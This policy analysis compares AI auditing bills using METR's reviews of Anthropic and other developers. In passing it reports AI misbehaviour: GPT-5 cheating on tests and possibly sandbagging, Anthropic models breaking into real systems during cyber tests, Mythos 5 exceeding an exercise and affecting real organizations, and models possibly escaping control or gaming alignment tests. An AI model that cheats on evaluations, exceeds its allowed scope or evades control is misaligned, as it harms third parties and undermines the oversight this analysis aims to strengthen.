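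The unredacted report changed METR's opinion of a safeguard but not its conclusion about the overall risk. The finding about monitoring may be the more useful one. If the risk is low mainly because the models can't do much harm yet, weak monitoring will matter more as they improve. An Illinois auditor should be able to see at least this much. But METR relied on examples Anthropic had chosen, and it couldn't tell from the report alone how typical they were.

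An earlier review shows that documents can't settle every question about a model's safety. In May, METR (2026) published its assessment of Anthropic's February argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the argument relied on a survey about how Anthropic used its own model. METR objected to the survey's small sample and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

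METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. If it had relied only on what Anthropic presented, it would probably have disagreed. METR could run those tests because the model, Claude Opus 4.6, was already public. With an unreleased model, an auditor entitled only to documents could have reported the flaws in the survey but would have had little basis for judging the risk.

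### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR later got much deeper access. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting "employee-like access". The Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the six-member team had company hardware and workspace, and that Anthropic could not veto publication of the team's risk analysis.

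METR published its findings on November 5. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave METR free use of its models.

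METR's review took about 27 weeks of one person's work and covered only how much AI was speeding up research at one company, Anthropic. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Even after that work, METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were close to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in its private report. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators.

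The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny, but "not yet" implies a comfortable margin that the private figures didn't show. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

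In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so the public can't check it. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to share its main conclusions and to disclose whether they depended on redacted evidence.

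That right would be easy to add to the bills. Illinois requires the developer to describe what it removed from an audit report and why, but the auditor is better placed to tell readers how much the missing evidence mattered.

### Shorter reviews of several developers

METR's earlier work covered more companies in less depth. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might deliberately cause harm. The four companies let METR test internal models and read the reasoning the models wrote out as they worked, according to METR's announcement, which backlist reposted as *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. METR wrote each company a private report, and the companies then approved which non-public evidence it could publish.

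| METR review | What METR saw | Time | Developer's control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four developers, February–March 2026 | Internal models, their written reasoning and non-public evidence | One-month assessment window | Approval of non-public evidence |
| Anthropic on misalignment, October 2026 | Internal version of the risk report | "Relatively lightweight" | Veto and redaction, neither used |
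| Anthropic on research speed, November 2026 | Private risk report, internal data and about 15 interviews | Eleven weeks, about 2.5 full-time staff | Redaction, which removed most of the key evidence |

Sometimes an evaluator needs answers more than documents. Before releasing GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI answered a checklist of METR's questions about whether the test results could be misleading. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers increased METR's confidence in its results. Access to the model's reasoning also helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose, and exposed many cases of cheating. The FRONTIER Act would give auditors a right to question staff, which would cover a checklist like this one. None of the bills would give auditors an express right to see a model's reasoning, though an IVO could make a good case for it.

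The prospect of an outside review can also make a company look harder at its own records. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed some transcripts, which the company noticed in August while collecting material to share with METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident. An auditor who asked only for finished reports wouldn't have prompted that discovery.

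These reviews suggest that the access in the Illinois Act is probably enough for an auditor to find weak arguments and broken promises, but not enough to judge a new model's safety. To do that, an assessor needs to test the model, question the staff, and have much more time than it takes to read a report. Among the private reviewers, the FRONTIER Act's IVOs would come closest to meeting these needs, although the bill doesn't make clear how much direct testing they could do. Under S. 2938, the Energy Department would have the materials it needed, but no framework to compare them with.

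### Standards for auditing AI

The Illinois Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In US financial auditing, "generally accepted auditing standards" are published rules on how to plan an audit, collect evidence and report the results. Separate rules, called accounting principles, cover how companies prepare their accounts, including when they may record a sale.

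An AI auditor could borrow a lot from the first set, because sampling test records and checking who signed them is much the same job in any industry. But AI safety has no accepted equivalent of the second set, so an auditor has no rule for deciding when a company may call a model safe.

This can affect compliance audits too. Suppose a developer's framework promises extra safeguards once its models are improving at twice the historical rate. METR's main estimate from Anthropic's benchmark scores was 1.9 times, but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny. Two competent auditors could look at the same records and disagree about whether the company had broken its promise.

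In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" safety is premature when the risk is losing control of AI. She has worked on METR's investigations but was writing in a personal capacity. She thinks that companies' claims about this risk are too vague to confirm or disprove, and that there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape control. Developers report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those tests.

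Cotra wants outside investigators to work more like scientists, forming hypotheses about the risk and publishing as much of the evidence as possible. Other companies could then copy methods that work, outside scientists could join the debate about standards, and everyone could see which evaluators did good work. Her argument is convincing for loss of control but applies less to narrower promises, because an auditor doesn't need a theory of misalignment to find out whether a company ran its biological weapons test. Her proposal also conflicts with the bills' confidentiality rules, and METR's November report shows how much a developer may want to redact.

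A poor standard can be worse than none if companies use it to claim that a system is safe. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that badly designed assessments could miss the most important causes of risk or protect companies more than the public. It cites a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools. Legislators seem to have defined the law's scope too narrowly to change employers' behavior much.

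In comments to California's working group on frontier models, CDT (2025) cited a 2024 paper by Stephen Casper and colleagues, *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, which argues that rigorous evaluation requires information about how a developer trained and deployed a model, not just the ability to query it. A standard for adequacy assessments would therefore need to specify the type of access as well as the tests.

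The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, describes such standards as a longer-term project that should develop alongside the science of evaluation. It also treats some outside assessments mainly as a way to obtain specialist expertise or extra testers during busy periods. Such assessments are useful, but they support a company's own testing and aren't audits.

More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September 2026 supporting standards for independent evaluators (Johnson, 2026, *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*). Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend by November whether California should define what counts as an adequate AI audit and require evaluators to work inside the leading developers.

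#### How sure does the auditor have to be?

Financial auditors offer different levels of assurance. In a full audit, they collect enough evidence to be reasonably confident that the accounts contain no serious errors. In a cheaper "review", they mostly question managers and look for odd figures, and they promise only limited assurance. METR's October review was closer to the second, as METR acknowledged.

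Illinois requires auditors to describe their methodology but doesn't list a level of assurance among the required contents of their reports. One audit could therefore involve a week of reading and another three months of interviews and tests, and both could conclude that the developer had "substantially complied". Readers would have to work out the difference from the methodology section. Legislators could require auditors to state plainly how confident they are and what evidence would have changed their conclusion.

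### Are there enough auditors?

Nobody seems to have a reliable count of the people who could audit a frontier developer. Tech Policy Press describes many assessment organizations as relatively small, with brittle funding that could leave them dependent on the companies they evaluate. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) identifies assessment quality, access to information and a lack of skills as problems for the wider AI assurance market.

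METR's work at Anthropic allows a rough estimate of how much labor the FRONTIER Act's assessments would take. The Act would require an assessment of about five very large developers every six months, or ten assessments a year. Anthropic's August report covered four kinds of risk. If an IVO spent as much time on each kind as METR spent on research speed, the ten assessments would take about 1,100 weeks of work a year, or 23 people working full time.

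The real number could easily be several times higher, because testing safeguards against biological weapons may take longer than analyzing benchmark data. Even then, a large accounting or consulting firm could hire that many people without much trouble. It is harder to find people who understand frontier models well enough to notice what a developer has missed, and who don't work for a developer or hope to.

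More organizations are starting to evaluate frontier models. Anthropic is also working with two evaluators, SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture. In November 2026, OpenAI named the startup Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors.

### Independence in a small field

METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by not taking payment from Anthropic. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and depends on access that Anthropic can withdraw. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges thinks many of METR's staff would have to step aside under the rules for accountants, who generally can't audit people they have lived with or dated.

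Access is the most serious problem, and a statute could partly fix it. Under the Illinois Act, a developer can't refuse an auditor, although it can replace one it finds too critical. Social ties between evaluators and developers are harder to address. A strict rule against them would exclude many people who know how these companies work. METR's published criticism of Anthropic suggests that evaluators with such ties can still be tough, but it doesn't show how much tougher an evaluator without them would have been.

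Evaluators have begun to write their own rules. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organizations, has a standard called AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that its checklist includes a question about whether evaluators currently work for the developer or a direct competitor, but none about recent jobs or pending offers. One member of METR's team at Anthropic was discussing a job there, and the team could still correctly answer "no" to the question about current work. Scientific journals often require much broader disclosure. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, for example, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

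California's AB 1405 would do better than AEF-1 here because it bans seeking a job during an audit, which would have ruled out those discussions if the law had covered the audit. The financial-interest rules in Illinois and the FRONTIER Act may not cover a job offer unrelated to the audit's results.

An auditor may also have financial ties to a competitor of the developer it audits. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI. Bak-Coleman notes that AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but wouldn't prohibit the arrangement. The Illinois Act wouldn't clearly prohibit it either, since it bars only financial interests between the auditor and the developer under audit. There is no public evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire, but a rival with a stake in an auditor could gain from a harsh report or from the confidential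 information behind it.

### What Enron does and doesn't teach

Companies also pay the firms that audit their finances. One famous auditing failure was Arthur Andersen's work for the energy company Enron, which collapsed in 2001 after hiding large debts. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, and Andersen would have risked losing both by being strict.

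Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, put a committee of independent directors in charge of hiring them, and required the lead partner on each audit to rotate. It also created a public board to inspect and discipline audit firms. Companies still pay their auditors, and inspectors have kept finding serious deficiencies, so the reforms reduced the conflict of interest but did not remove it.

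By this comparison, Illinois has adopted only the easier reforms, since it doesn't clearly ban consulting and no public body inspects the auditors' work. The FRONTIER Act's licensing comes closest to an inspection system, but it covers only IVOs. None of these bills takes the choice of auditor away from the developer. A state could do that by charging developers a fee and assigning the auditors itself.

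Comparing AI auditing to financial auditing probably makes it look easier than it is. A large accounting firm with hundreds of clients can afford to lose one much more easily than an independent verification organization (IVO) could. False accounts also tend to be discovered eventually, because the company runs out of cash and investors sue. A mistaken safety assessment might not be discovered until the model caused a disaster, and if no disaster happened, nobody would know whether the assessment had been correct.

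The timing of oversight also matters. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the FRONTIER Act a meaningful step but argues that oversight "begins too late" without truly independent verification and records made at the time of the events. An annual auditor can't reconstruct a test that nobody recorded, which is a good reason for record-keeping duties like the one in SB 1047.

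### Secrets, weights and tests that escape

Developers have good reasons to limit access. Anthropic says that some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors, and that some, such as details about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. An evaluator who works with several developers would also be an attractive target, because one break-in could expose all their secrets.

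In August, METR (2026) disclosed two attacks on its systems. In March, someone stole one of its access keys for public models and used a large amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security afterwards.

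The simplest protection is to keep the material on the developer's systems. METR's team used Anthropic's hardware and workspace, so it could study internal data without keeping its own copy. An assessor could test an unreleased model in the same way, without copying the weights. However, the developer could watch what the assessor was doing and prepare for it. A contract can also require confidentiality and let the developer review the report before publication. These measures answer most of the objection to deep access, but they make it harder for the public to check the results, as METR's November report shows.

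The bills pay less attention to the danger that a test will harm someone else. All four break-ins that Anthropic disclosed happened during cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. They were also running without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its released models, which is normal for such tests.

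Government testers can make this kind of mistake too. In 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with the model's cyber safeguards off and internet access deliberately on. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer allows internet access by default in these tests.

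Containment is as important as confidentiality for tests like these. A developer in Illinois could use its security protocols to insist on an isolated network. S. 2938 has no rules on containing the tests it would require. The FRONTIER Act doesn't include public safety among the reasons for restricting an IVO, the private reviewer most likely to run such tests. However, the Under Secretary could make secure testing a condition of an IVO's license.
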